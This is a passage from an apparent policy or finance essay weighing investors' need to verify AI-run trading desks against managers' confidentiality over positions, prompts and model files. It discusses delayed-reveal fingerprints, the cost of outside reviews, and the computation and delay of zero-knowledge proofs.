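Managers' strongest objection to these checks is that a trading strategy loses value when others learn it. An investor who sees a desk's positions every day could copy them, trade ahead of them or train a model to imitate them. A confidentiality clause offers little protection if the manager cannot detect the leak. Prompts and model files are even more sensitive, because a competitor could use them to reproduce the whole desk.

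Investors can reply that checking limits requires the holdings and trades but not the model. Simmons & Simmons also point out that a manager can explain how a system operates without disclosing its technology. Under *Mandato*, a record can contain a fingerprint in place of a sensitive detail, and the manager reveals the detail later. For example, a manager could record a fingerprint of the reasons for a trade today and reveal the reasons in 90 days, when they are less useful to a competitor. The fingerprint should include a random number, or the investor could discover the hidden detail by trying every likely possibility.

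The investor has the better case for seeing the holdings in a separate account, because it owns them. But the manager has the better case for keeping its prompts and model files confidential, provided that an independent reviewer can inspect them after a serious breach.

Cost is a harder objection for small investors to answer. An outside review that costs $150,000 a year takes 0.15% of a $100 million account but 1.5% of a $10 million one, which could exceed the manager's fee. Several investors in the same fund could share one review, and AIMA argues that standard questions reduce managers' work. *Show Me You Comply Without Showing Me Anything* tested zero-knowledge proofs on financial risk auditing and examined how performance changes as models become more complex. Checking a list of trades against a few limits takes far less computation than proving every step of a large model.

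Proofs also add delay. The agent in *VET Your Agent* took about 5.8 seconds to produce a decision with its proof. That would hardly matter to a fund that trades once a day, but a desk that quotes prices all day could not wait that long. Such a desk could trade first and produce the proof afterwards, but the investor would then learn of a breach only after the trade was done.
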